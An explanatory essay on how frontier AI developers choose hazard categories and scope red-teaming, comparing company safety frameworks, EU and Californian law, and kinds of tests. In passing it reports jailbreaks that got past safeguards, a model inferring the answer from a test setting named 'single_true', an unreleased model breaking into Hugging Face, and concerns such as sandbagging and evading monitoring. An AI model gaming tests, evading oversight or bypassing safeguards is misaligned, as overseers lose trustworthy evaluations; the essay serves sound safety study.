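# How frontier AI developers scope red-teaming around predefined risk categories

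## What red-teaming is and what it means to scope it

In AI red-teaming, people or software probe a model for harmful abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, red-team a model before releasing it and often again afterwards. A tester might try to persuade a chatbot to help break into a company network, or give it a long computer task and check whether it oversteps its permissions.

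Testers cannot probe for everything, so someone has to decide beforehand which dangers they will look for, which version of the model they will use and what will count as a result. Those decisions are the scope of the exercise. At the large developers, they mostly start from a short list of hazard categories, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack, or loss of human control over an AI system. Whether testers who work from such a list can still notice a danger missing from it depends on how the list is turned into instructions and tasks.

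### Red-teaming, benchmarks and monitoring

The meaning of "red teaming" has shifted. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?*, a brief from an industry body of frontier developers, defines it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. OpenAI repeated that definition in a submission to the US standards agency NIST, but by November 2025 it was using a narrower one. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "red teaming" only for stress tests of particular safeguards, and "subject-matter expert probing" for sessions in which specialists try out what a model can do. Under that definition, a biologist who spends a day finding out how much a model could help a poisoner is not red-teaming. Researchers mostly keep the broad sense, and so do many practitioners, though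 *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of practitioners at several kinds of employer, found some staff at outsourcing firms who used the term to mean a simulated attack aimed at technical risks.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard scoring method, so that others can repeat it and compare models. A red-teamer changes the next question based on the last answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports using both methods on the same model. In one test, the company gave Astra a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity and counted refusals. This set works as a benchmark even though red-teaming software wrote the prompts. In another test, attacking models read each of Astra's replies and adjusted their approach over several turns. When the attackers had *n* attempts, Astra passed only if it avoided giving unsafe help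 in all *n*.

As that example suggests, red-teaming and safety benchmarking overlap. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes automated red-teaming as a process in which a human tester sets the objective, one model writes the attacks, the target model answers them, and a judge model decides whether each answer is a failure. Such a system can try far more variations than a person could, but it may still search only for the failures that its judge scores. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that these methods blur the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking. Developers also blur it when they turn red-teaming findings into benchmarks. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator,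 found gaps around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, and that the company then used their prompts as seeds for automated tests.

Another method, the controlled trial, compares people who have the model with people who have only a web search, for example. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* lists controlled trials alongside benchmarks and red-teaming, as a way to measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

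Unlike these methods, monitoring covers real use. OpenAI monitors for misaligned behaviour in every Astra session outside the company that involves tool use. Monitoring can catch things that no tester thought to try, but only once people are already using the model.

### Who tests, and on what terms

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 (system card, September 2026) in-house. Some external evaluators are individual experts under contract. OpenAI (2023) put out an open call for a Red Teaming Network of paid specialists, in fields from chemistry and cybersecurity to child safety and linguistics, who work under non-disclosure agreements. Others are independent organisations with their own methods, such as METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Governments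 also have testers, chiefly at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to OpenAI, a CAISI team tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user, for new security flaws.

Developers want outsiders to do fairly specific things. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions: to confirm the developer's own results, to test its safety claims by different methods, and to supply expertise or extra staff. None of these is a search for dangers the developer has left out, although the Forum expects fresh perspectives to turn up issues.

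Developers scope and report red-teaming in three documents. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks, when they require stronger safeguards, and how it decides on release. The framework ties these safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability set in advance. The brief tells testers which areas to probe, which version of the model to use, and how to report. The version matters because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, so developers often give testers a helpful-only model, one that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. (Anthropic's still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks.) The system card, which the developer publishes with the model, describes the tests and their results.

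### From DALL-E 2 to the published frameworks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red-teaming from military war games through cybersecurity to AI. OpenAI says its external red-teaming of frontier models began with DALL-E 2, and a press report in the AI Incident Database says it invited 23 outside researchers in February 2022. That August it began recruiting 41 specialists to test GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, fairness, law, education, economics and healthcare. For GPT-4o, in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 people who together spoke 45 languages, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Anthropic focused on one risk when it spent more than 150 hours over six months of 2023 working with biosecurity experts on whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. In July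 2023 many leading companies committed to a set of safety practices, which the UK government says include model evaluations and red-teaming. The first safety framework appeared that September. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish one, and twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks set thresholds for far fewer areas than the GPT-4 testers covered. METR finds that the most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

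### Three levels of scope

A category such as "biological weapons" is too broad to test, so developers narrow it further. They first write a threat model, which describes who or what could cause the harm with the AI model, and by what steps. Then they choose a task to represent the threat model in the test.

The Claude Mythos 5.1 system card gives a simple example from the hazard category of chemical and biological weapons. One threat model in that category, which Anthropic calls CB-1, concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who use the model's help to make and deploy a known kind of weapon. Anthropic can't safely test this directly, so it uses substitute tasks, including a set of virology questions with images. The model's score on these questions counts as evidence of whether it could help such people.

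Each step leaves something out. CB-1 covers a person with little training who wants a known weapon. Anthropic has a separate threat model, CB-2, for a well-funded team that wants a new one. Neither covers a careless but well-meaning researcher. Turning a threat model into tasks leaves out more, because a set of questions measures knowledge, while a weapons project also takes materials, patience and practical skill. In 2023, Anthropic addressed this by having experts first name the barriers that stop people from doing harm, then design tasks to show whether a model could remove them. Even so, the Forum advises outside reviewers to ask whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. Besides question sets, Anthropic uses panels of experts and non-experts, who probe the model across the whole course of a weapons project and score how much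 help it gives.

The EU's code of practice takes a similar approach. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it asks providers to write a scenario for each risk they have identified and then run evaluations that target that risk.

Much confusion about scope arises because a developer can fix one level and leave another open. When Microsoft first had access to GPT-4 in 2022, more than 20 of its specialists probed the raw model to find as many risks and failure modes as they could. All three levels were open. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how far it would bring a novice towards competence. The experts chose the tasks, but OpenAI had already set the category and the threat model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute attacked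 the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 using malicious requests that OpenAI supplied. The testers were free to choose how to get the model to comply.

Structured testing covers domains and threat models fixed in advance, while in open-ended testing the tester chooses what to look for. Ahmad and colleagues make roughly this distinction, but the industry also uses "open-ended" for testing that gives the tester less freedom. Both the Forum and OpenAI apply the term to assessments in which outsiders bring their own methods, and OpenAI adds that the result should concern "a particular frontier capability". An evaluator can therefore be free to use any method but have no choice of subject. At the other extreme, one practitioner in *Organization Matters* described a team that works from a predetermined list of keywords, which settles almost everything before testing begins.

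### Three kinds of new finding

If a tester with the CB-1 brief finds something that nobody at the company has seen before, it could be new in three different ways.

A red-teaming finding could be a new way to trigger a listed hazard. For example, the model refuses a dangerous question, the tester rephrases it, and the model answers. The hazard and the route from the answer to the harm were already known, and only the weakness in the safeguard is new. The UK institute's testers found such a weakness in GPT-5.5 with a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that got the model to comply across the malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. Testers of DALL-E found another with "visual synonyms", descriptions that got past the filters on sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Findings like these are comparatively easy to act on because the developer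 already has a policy that the output breaks.

It could instead be a new pathway inside a listed category. For example, the model might be mediocre at teaching biology but very good at managing projects, and would help a group of amateurs most by dividing the work and keeping them to a schedule. The harm is still a biological weapon, but the developer had assumed that what amateurs lacked was knowledge, so the virology questions would never have revealed the problem. A better filter on virology answers does little about it, so the developer has to rewrite the threat model and find new tasks.

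It could also be an unlisted hazard, a danger outside the categories the testers were asked to examine. During a long session, the biologist might notice that the model encourages a user's delusions, which has nothing to do with weapons and may not fit any box on the reporting form. Such hazards need not involve an attacker. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that the field usually pictures a threat as a malicious person or an unexpected query. Neither describes slow harm to an ordinary user well. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's speech, it found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice unprompted, with no attacker involved.

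How a finding is classified depends on the developer's list of risk categories. Google DeepMind's framework lists harmful manipulation of people as a category and OpenAI's does not, so the same behaviour could be a new trigger at one company and an unlisted hazard at the other. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) helps a little by separating an issue, such as hate speech, from an example of it and from an attack that elicits it. A new attack is a new trigger, but a new issue could be a new pathway or an unlisted hazard, depending on how the developer has defined its categories.

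Claims to have found "novel risks" seldom make these distinctions. Ahmad and colleagues put the discovery of novel risks first among the purposes of external red-teaming, and by this they mean risks that come from new abilities, new media such as speech, or changed behaviour. They treat triggers separately, under stress tests, but don't distinguish between the other two kinds. In Microsoft's second round of testing, on the Bing chatbot, the team worked from an established list of risks and "still identified a series of new risks". This may be good evidence that testers with a list can find risks outside it, but the Forum doesn't name any of the new risks, and the phrase could equally describe a series of new jailbreaks.

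The same ambiguity lies behind an apparent disagreement about what red-teaming is good for. The Forum's taxonomy describes it as effective at "novel risk exploration". *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants in a September 2023 workshop for UK policymakers thought it useful for known risks but weak on unknown or chronic ones. These views can both be right, because a team that keeps finding new jailbreaks and new routes to a weapon is exploring novel risks in the Forum's sense, but may never have looked at a risk outside the list.

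## How a hazard gets onto a developer's list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the clearest published rule for deciding which hazards to list. It sets five criteria for the dangers the company tracks most closely. OpenAI wrote the first version in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. In August 2026, it announced a further revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but it still applied version 2 when it assessed its Astra model two weeks later in *Path to Astra*.

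### OpenAI's five criteria

The process starts with a broad risk assessment. OpenAI's staff draw on their own research and, where they think it appropriate, on academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government. If they conclude that some ability of frontier models creates a real risk of severe harm, the company can put it in one of two groups. It measures a tracked category at every release the framework covers, and prepares safeguards in advance. It studies a research category further, without the same duty to test. To become a tracked category, a risk has to meet all five criteria:

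1. Plausible: someone can describe a causal pathway from the ability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
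5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists once the outcome has occurred.

Biological weapons easily meet all five criteria. A model could coach a novice through the laboratory work, and specialists have written tests for five stages of the process, from the first idea to the release of the agent. An epidemic could kill thousands. OpenAI assumes that the novice could not have done this with the tools of 2021, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading.

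The chatbot that encourages a user's delusions fits the criteria much less well. The pathway is plausible, and a tester could score the replies. But the harm reaches one person at a time, over weeks, and the company can change the model when it notices. Even if the total harm across many users were large, it would be hard to argue that it was immediate or beyond remedy. OpenAI made its criteria strict on purpose and says its other safety work covers less severe harms. Still, the last criterion excludes some harms because they are slow, however large they are.

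Applying the criteria can also split a category. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI tracked "model autonomy" as one risk. In version 2, it divided this risk into three parts and kept tracking only AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI judged this part plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and had separate tests for it. It made the other two parts, acting alone over long periods and surviving or copying itself without human help, research categories because their threat models were not mature enough.

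OpenAI tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each one, it writes a threat model that its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, must approve. It then sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process without human involvement. In self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

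Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model goes through automated tests for the thresholds in the tracked categories. If the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include red-teaming by human experts or an outside evaluation. Red-teaming under this framework mainly helps OpenAI decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Listed categories don't all get the same protection. A critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. High capability in self-improvement calls only for tighter security.

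### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The 2023 framework also tracked persuasion. OpenAI dropped it in version 2 and did not make it a research category either.

OpenAI gave two main reasons. It said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, given its definition of severe harm, though it did not say which of the five criteria it failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide remedies. OpenAI announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. A year later, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it added that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before it.

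The argument for monitoring has some merit because a laboratory score for persuasiveness leaves out the fake accounts, audience and repetition that an influence campaign depends on, which appear only in use. But monitoring starts after the public already has the model. Investigators looking for coordinated campaigns could also miss a model that manipulates its user when no campaign is involved.

The argument from severity is weaker. Persuasion may fail OpenAI's criteria because its harms are slow and hard to trace, but such harms can still be large. If a model helped to swing an election, it would be hard to count the deaths or dollars of damage that followed. Google DeepMind keeps the category, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, which concerns models whose manipulative ability someone could misuse to cause large-scale harm. Lawmakers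 and online platforms would also be better placed to design society-level remedies if they knew how persuasive each new model was.

OpenAI says it still studies its models' persuasive and relational abilities, including their effects on emotional well-being. But it no longer commits to measuring persuasion at each covered release or to holding a model back until safeguards are ready.

### The lists now in force

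Other developers' lists partly overlap with OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers three areas, including loss of control, which Meta added in the latest version.

| Developer and version | Main categories | Differences from the others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Five research categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological threats |
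| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields | No threshold for cyberattack or for nuclear weapons |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | The only one of the four with a threshold for manipulation |
| Meta, version 2 | Chemical and biological weapons; cybersecurity; loss of control | No category for nuclear weapons or manipulation |

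Anthropic doesn't present its list as complete. It says the policy focuses on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage policy and research on social effects deal with other concerns. Under the policy, Anthropic must also publish regular Risk Reports that state its criteria for choosing threat models. OpenAI states its criteria in the framework itself, so they stay the same across models unless the company revises the framework.

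Google DeepMind says its staff consider a wide range of risks, using internal lists of possible harms, their own expertise and outside research. They then pick the areas where they think severe harm is most likely to arise from future models. The company says it keeps looking for further areas. In April 2026 it added no new areas, but it did add lower thresholds, for significant rather than severe harm, in CBRN and in AI research and misalignment.

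All four developers list chemical and biological weapons, and all four list some way in which AI could escape control or speed up its own development. The developers have read each other's lists, so their choices are not independent. OpenAI says that Meta's earlier framework partly informed its five criteria, and that it adopted a form of reporting similar to Anthropic's. Google DeepMind cites both OpenAI and Anthropic among the work that informs its framework. The developers may also agree because these hazards really are the worst ones.

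### What the law adds

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 2.1 and Appendix 1 of the Code, signatories must assess four specified risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also draw on documents and past incidents to compile a wider list of risks that their model could pose, and decide which of these count as systemic.

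The wider list could in principle include hazards that OpenAI's criteria exclude. METR (2025) has written a model framework, based on the Code, that companies can adapt. It defines a systemic risk as a reasonably foreseeable risk of widespread damage to public health or safety, basic rights, security or society as a whole. Under that definition, a chatbot that fed the delusions of very many users might well qualify as a risk to public health, even if the harm were gradual.

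So far, little of the wider list appears in what the companies publish. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 partly to meet the Code, and its four categories are the four that the Code specifies. The document is a public summary, so OpenAI may have considered other risks and set them aside. Other developers add little. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both list automated research, and Anthropic's version extends to fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, where sudden progress could upset the balance of power. None of the four developers has a category for gradual harm to ordinary users, though a broad reading of manipulation might cover some of it.

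California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. OpenAI also uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with this law, and that document sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would be five times the Californian threshold but far below the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires hundreds of billions of dollars in damage for a harm to be severe. But the Californian definition covers only single incidents, and fifty deaths over a year among unconnected users would probably count as fifty incidents.

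Legal duties have already changed what companies list. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattack or nuclear weapons, but according to Anthropic, its separate framework for California covers both. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 and brought it back as manipulation in its 2026 governance framework. Each company now keeps a voluntary list alongside the legal one. OpenAI (2026) calls its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

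Companies have influenced the law in turn. The research centre GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a law under which developers would test for "a defined set of catastrophic risks", including biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. If lawmakers take their categories from companies, and companies then cite the law for theirs, a hazard left out early could stay out for a long time.

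### Hazards that nobody can measure yet

OpenAI's second criterion can keep a hazard off its list, because a hazard without a good test cannot become a tracked category, and the company has less reason to pay for a test of a hazard it does not track.

Even an extremely severe hazard can be left off a developer's tracked list if the developer can't fully study it. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats from its tracked list to its research categories in 2025. It said that much of the knowledge needed to build a working bomb is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which make the threat less plausible but no harder to measure. OpenAI still checks that its models refuse dangerous questions about weapons, but those checks don't measure how much a model could help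 someone who got past the refusal.

Anthropic makes a similar choice in its threshold for automated research. The threshold covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, but for now the company tests only for AI research, partly because it finds that field "more tractable to assess". A model that greatly sped up weapons development but was mediocre at AI research could cross the threshold as written without failing any of the tests.

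OpenAI's research categories partly address the problem. For each, the company promises to develop the threat model, work on better measurements and publish summaries where it can. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the findings and can recommend changes to the framework. One sign of progress is that, by May 2026, OpenAI's governance framework graded loss of control in three tiers, based on how well a model can act alone, deceive people and evade monitoring. These abilities overlap with several of the research categories. OpenAI still described most of this scheme as exploratory.

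But a research category has no deadline, and on its own it does little to delay a release. For long-range autonomy, for example, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment, but only for models that already have High or Critical capability in a tracked category. Someone at the company also has to recognise a danger before it can become a research category, so the scheme helps with hazards that people know about but cannot test for, not with hazards that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's 2023 framework listed identifying unknown risks as one of its elements. In version 2, OpenAI relies on the general risk assessment and periodic reviews of the list to do this.

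A legal duty does not guarantee that a developer will test for a hazard. The EU Code includes harmful manipulation, and OpenAI lists it, but the company has set no tiers for it and estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks.

Anthropic's policy suggests another option, which is to keep a threshold even when the measurements are poor. The company has kept its threshold for automated research, although it reworded it twice in 2026 and admits that it has been hard to make testable. Since 2024, Anthropic has also asked its staff to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance, because "predefined tests may miss emerging risks". An argument can use evidence that no benchmark supplies, such as the pace of the company's own research, but it still depends on its writers having thought of the right dangers. In Anthropic's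 *Risk Report* (2026), the case that misaligned AI poses little risk rests on eight claims, including that the company's threat modelling is sufficient.

### The case for fixed lists

Developers have good reasons to work from a fixed list all the same. Most of them concern how to spend limited time and skill.

A list lets testers examine each hazard in depth. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company first published its framework well before its models came near the present thresholds. It had time to build tests for each stage of a biological attack. A team told to look for everything would have had far less time for each danger. Anthropic struggled to test thoroughly even with a short list. Its early policy required a full assessment every three months, and staff sacrificed thoroughness to test that frequently, so the company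 lengthened the interval in 2024. Detailed tests are useful only if the threat model is right, though. Years of work on tests of laboratory knowledge would reveal little about a model whose main contribution to an attack was keeping a group of amateurs organised.

Expertise is also scarce. Few people can judge whether a protocol for growing a pathogen would work, and fewer still have the clearance to discuss nuclear weapons design. A developer that knows its categories well ahead can find these people and arrange for government help. This is a strong reason to choose categories in advance for weapons, but a weak one for many other risks, because teachers, social workers and psychiatrists are not as scarce. OpenAI recruited specialists in education, law and healthcare to test GPT-4. A developer could add a few such people and still keep its virologists, who can't be expected to notice the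 early signs of emotional dependence.

Fixed categories also make it possible to compare models. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, whereas it had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as High. An open search might turn up different problems in each model, so that nobody could say which was more dangerous. Comparisons between companies are harder. Anthropic warns that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it changed two of its own thresholds during 2026. The need for comparison justifies a core of standard tests, which a developer can run while other testers search freely.

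OpenAI defends its high bar by arguing that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size. That is hard to dispute if the risks can be ranked beforehand, but the ranking depends on forecasts of what models can do, and these go wrong even for listed hazards. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Cyberattack had been on OpenAI's list since 2023, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, by its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what it could do. There may be no forecast at all for an unlisted hazard, in which case it gets no priority, however severe it is.

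Accountability may be the best argument for published thresholds, because outsiders can see when a company has to act and check whether it did. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It tightened security, extended its monitoring and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. OpenAI's written rule requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so outsiders could argue about whether the new controls met that standard and whether a partial pause was enough. They could not hold OpenAI to a similar rule for persuasion, because it no longer had a threshold for that risk.

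The company that writes the list can also shorten it, as OpenAI did. Laws make this harder. Anthropic welcomed the Californian act partly because it stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. But a company can keep every commitment and still miss a danger that none of them covers. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds is considered an acceptable risk to release. If such a model had a serious hazard that wasn't listed, Google would have to rely on its other safety policies to catch it.

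## How a category becomes instructions, testers and tasks

Once a hazard is on the list, the developer has to find people to test for it, give them a model and tell them what to do. In a November 2024 paper, Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this with outside testers. In what they call a campaign, staff choose testers to suit the priority areas, decide which version of the model to share, prepare an interface and instructions, and finally turn the results into repeatable tests. Only some of the testing described in the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra follows this pattern.

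### Choosing the questions and the people

OpenAI's staff make the initial choice of areas because they have seen the early test results and know which abilities to expect. They also consider policy problems with earlier models and how people will probably use the new one. Ideally, they then set a question for each area: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For biological weapons, the answer might be the risk of a known disease, to the public, posed by a novice with the model's help.

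Each part of that answer affects what testers look for. If staff replace the novice with a hurried scientist who trusts a wrong answer, testers have to look for confident mistakes instead of useful help. The paper's sample questions for the natural sciences cover both, since they are about the model's limitations as well as its abilities. The sample question for violence and self-harm covers only whether the model refuses to support them, so a model could pass by refusing every request for a method, even if it missed signs that a user was in distress.

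The paper's list of sample areas has 16 entries, including law, medicine, privacy and elections, and is much broader than OpenAI's three tracked categories. The entry on persuasiveness includes the question of whether a model is more willing to form emotional attachments. A tester working on that question might well notice a chatbot that encouraged a user's delusions. But each campaign has its own priorities, and for the o1 reasoning models OpenAI lists jailbreaks, attack planning, the natural sciences and broader topics such as AI research.

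OpenAI then recruits people who know those areas, so the testers' expertise follows the list. A virologist may not notice that a model flatters its users, or think it worth reporting. OpenAI offsets this a little by varying its testers' age, education, location and language as well as their profession. Ahmad and colleagues also say that outside testers help to "further specify or broaden" the areas as they work. Testers can therefore add hazards that the first list missed, but OpenAI chose those testers for the areas already on it.

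By 2026, outsiders were also helping with threat models. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders to prepare for models that might reach its Critical threshold in biology. They helped it define five bottlenecks that a model might remove: creative ideas, novel design, laboratory work, operational help and laboratory automation. Operational help might include keeping a group of amateurs organised. However, all four tests that OpenAI now uses for this threshold measure novel design. Participants could suggest new pathways to a biological weapon for the threat model, but dangers outside biology were beyond the workshop's scope.

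### Choosing the model, the screen and the form

Testers can receive anything from a raw model without safeguards to the finished product. Ahmad and colleagues say that an early, unprotected version may suit an open-ended search for new risks. But it is harder to use, often less helpful, and different from what the public will get, so some findings will be out of date by release. The finished product has all the safeguards and tools that users get, but people are already using it by then. Testing only the raw model may miss hazards that come from the product, such as the way it connects to other services.

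OpenAI gave the non-profit SecureBio several versions of Astra: a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only model and two configurations with safeguards. This let SecureBio measure both what the model could do and what it would refuse, but only in biology.

The interface also affects what testers do. With programmatic access they can send thousands of prompts, while in the ordinary chat product they are more likely to behave like customers. OpenAI has also used feedback platforms where testers see several answers side by side and respond to set questions about them. Ahmad and colleagues note that a chat screen leaves more room to explore than a data-labelling screen, which "funnels testers into specific tasks". A tester who only compares single answers won't see a delusion that builds up over two weeks of conversation.

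Finally, testers record their findings on a reporting form, which commonly has fields for the prompt and response, the category of the finding, a risk rating, and notes on how they chose the rating. Standard answers make it easier to compare reports and reuse the prompts in automated tests. But a tester whose finding fits no category must pick the nearest one or explain the problem in the notes, and how the finding is then handled depends on how the developer sorts its reports. Testers may also have to rate harms outside their expertise. A virologist, for example, can judge how dangerous a protocol is but has no special knowledge of psychological harm. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the forms will have to change to record long conversations and tool use.

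### Structured and open-ended instructions

The instructions usually describe the model, its safeguards, the interface and the priority areas. OpenAI often gives open-ended instructions for exploratory work on new risks. In structured testing, it may also tell testers how to present their findings.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend open-ended exploration by human testers when a system is so new that nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would measure. This kind of testing revealed the gaps in DALL-E 3. Structured testing suits a developer that already has a specific question, such as whether the model breaks a particular policy. Exploration can also lead to structured tests. After testers found that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, OpenAI built further tests of whether one model could encrypt a message and another could read it.

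OpenAI's earlier choices limit even open-ended testing. Before a tester reads "explore as you choose", OpenAI has usually picked that person for their domain and decided which model version to provide. A chemist who is free to test anything will probably still start with chemistry. To find a wider range of hazards, OpenAI would have to change its recruitment as well as its instructions.

Some of the expert testing in the Astra card differs greatly from the 2024 method. OpenAI's security specialists set Astra the goal of breaking into well-defended software but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research. They supervised for safety and checked the results. This is the right design for measuring what a model can do alone. But an expert who saw something odd could only make a note of it, whereas the 2024 method let experts ask about it straight away.

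The same card also reports tests well outside the tracked categories. In one group, simulated users hold long conversations with the model about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The users adapt to the model's replies, so these tests could show whether it gradually encourages a delusion much better than a single prompt could. The score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies, so it would not fall if the model did harm in a way that no policy covered.

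### What the main kinds of task measure

Testers need tasks as well as a brief. Developers and external evaluators mostly use four kinds of task, and each produces a score that leaves something out.

| Task | What goes in | What produces the score | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Fixed questions, often with results from human experts | Share of correct answers | Practical skill, and any danger nobody wrote a question about |
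| Uplift trial | People doing a task, some with the model and some without | Difference between the groups | Tasks outside the trial, and effects that appear later |
| Simulated network | A goal, some tools and a set of simulated computers | Whether the model reaches the goal, or how far it gets | Whatever the simulation lacks, such as real staff |
| Bounty | A rule for winning a prize, and outside attackers | Submissions that satisfy the rule | Anything the rule doesn't reward, and how hard people tried |

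OpenAI used four question sets to decide whether Astra had reached High capability in biology. It assumes that a lack of laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn by doing, is one of the main things holding novices back, and all four sets test for that skill. One set has 322 virology questions from SecureBio, each with up to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. In a trial, 36 virologists averaged 22%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly what the top fifth of them achieved, and Astra scored 56%.

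The scores depend on how refusals are counted. On another set, of 60 questions about practical know-how, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%. But it had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. With this more cautious scoring, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI also thinks two of the sets may have become too easy to be informative.

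OpenAI uses its biology tests as the indicator for chemical weapons risk too, reasoning that biological threats could be more severe. The tests could therefore understate the chemical weapons risk from a model that is unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at virology.

Test transcripts sometimes reveal flaws that the scores don't. OpenAI has retired a test in which the model had to find the one protein in five that would bind to a target. The model wasn't supposed to know that there was only one. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some interim versions of the model had worked this out from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included the phrase "single_true".

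An uplift trial tests for real harm more directly than a question set does, because people have to understand the model's advice and act on it. OpenAI says that further laboratory trials could change its view that Astra belongs at High. The choice of task still limits what a trial can find. If each volunteer works alone on a laboratory procedure, the trial doesn't test whether the model could coordinate ten of them. It could record that a volunteer came to trust the model too much only if the researchers asked about this.

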